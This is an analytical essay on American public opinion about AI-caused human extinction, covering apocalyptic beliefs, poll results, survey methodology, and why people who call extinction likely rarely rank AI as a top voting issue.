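Some people may accept forecasts of AI catastrophe because they already expect the world to end. Matthew Billet and colleagues asked people in the United States and Canada how soon they thought the end would come, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Nearly a third of Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime.

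The details of people's beliefs about the end of the world mattered more than a general sense of doom. People who thought humans would cause the end tended to see greater global risks, including technological ones, and to support drastic action against them. Those who thought it was in God's hands were less inclined to support prevention. Some people also expect the end to be good because they think something better will follow, so they might partly welcome a forecast of extinction.

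In April 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) let people name up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who is worried about all of these might add AI to the list without having heard any argument about it. Researchers could separate a person's worry about AI from their general pessimism by asking about several dangers in the same survey.

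In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, so lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main source of worry. The more knowledgeable group may have learned about the danger, worry may have led them to read about AI, or they may call themselves knowledgeable because they have heard the warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September, people under 30 expressed more concern about the pace of AI than people over 60. This suggests that fear doesn't come mainly from older people who find the technology strange.

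Research on personality and AI catastrophe is thinner. One study of people's feelings about a *technological singularity*, a point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the results, had 159 participants. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.05, which is negligible, to 0.34, which is substantial by the standards of personality research. Researchers can use such a study to decide which traits to look at next, but not to rank them.

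If people who score high on "AI pessimism aversion" also give low estimates of the risk, they may be dismissing it because they dislike bad news, or they may have studied the arguments and found them weak. Both groups will be reluctant to sit through another gloomy lecture and will answer the questionnaire in much the same way, so a larger sample wouldn't help tell them apart.

### How a correlation could hide the need for closure

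None of these national polls measured respondents' need for closure. Adding a short scale for it to one of them would be cheap, but the obvious way to analyze the results could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

A zero correlation between the need for closure and estimated AI risk doesn't show that wanting a definite answer has no effect on what people believe. Suppose a pollster finds ten people with a high need for closure and ten with a low one. In the first group, five have seized on a warning and put the risk of catastrophe at 90%, and five have seized on a dismissal and put it at 0%. Everyone in the second group has stayed undecided and says 45%. Both groups average 45%, so the correlation is zero, even though the need for closure determines who takes a firm position and who stays undecided in this example.

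The pollster should look instead at how far each estimate lies from the middle and how sure people say they are. Even if these measures are linked to a dislike of uncertainty, either could cause the other. People who have studied AI closely and reached a firm conclusion may grow tired of other people's hedging, and so agree more strongly with statements about disliking uncertainty.

Surveying the same people over time would help establish the order of events. If people with a high need for closure in January had become surer of their views by June, in whichever direction, that increase could not have caused their answers in January. Something else, such as a stressful job, might still have caused both. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign what people hear, as they did in the experiments with messages.

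### From belief to priority and action

The widest gap in the polls is between expecting AI to cause human extinction and ranking AI as an important issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction. Among the other voters, about 4 in 73, or 5%, ranked AI. Both percentages are approximate because of rounding, but people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely to vote on it than people who don't.

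The Argument's headline takes this to mean that they "don't care". That is too strong, because each voter could name only two issues, and AI may have come third. There are several other possible reasons for the gap:

- **They may not have meant it.** Calling extinction "likely" in a poll costs nothing, and some people who say it probably have only a vague sense that AI is dangerous.
- **They may expect it to happen much later.** A person who thinks AI will finish humanity off in 300 years can reasonably put the price of food first.
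- **It may not feel personal.** In April 61% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would affect society "a lot", but only 19% said so of their own lives. Taken literally this is absurd for anyone who expects extinction.
- **They may have nobody to vote for.** In the Associated Press and NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 23% and 21% preferred the Democrats and the Republicans. An issue can't easily decide a vote if the voter sees no difference between the candidates.

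Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, combines a few of these. His main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Climate change has produced a similar gap. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that over half of young people in one international survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had not surged. So the gap probably comes less from AI risk being speculative than from how people treat large, slow or shared dangers.

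Support for policy is higher than belief in the risks. In September, 86% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. At least 13% must therefore support such standards without being concerned about human survival. That is sensible, since standards could also prevent fraud or protect children. When pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

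Support drops when the question mentions what people would give up. Politico's poll asked respondents to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Even then, respondents were only choosing between two statements and did not have to accept a higher tax bill or a worse phone.

There is less evidence on whether people act on their concern. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 51% said they used it for research, so at least 31% were concerned and still used it. This doesn't show that their concern is insincere, because one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction. Better measures would be whether people write to a politician, give money or change their vote, but pollsters have rarely asked about these in connection with AI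 catastrophe.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects voters' priorities to change quickly if the danger stops being theoretical. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. If he is right, a serious accident could make AI a leading issue without changing many people's minds about extinction, because a quarter of voters already call extinction likely but rank other issues higher.
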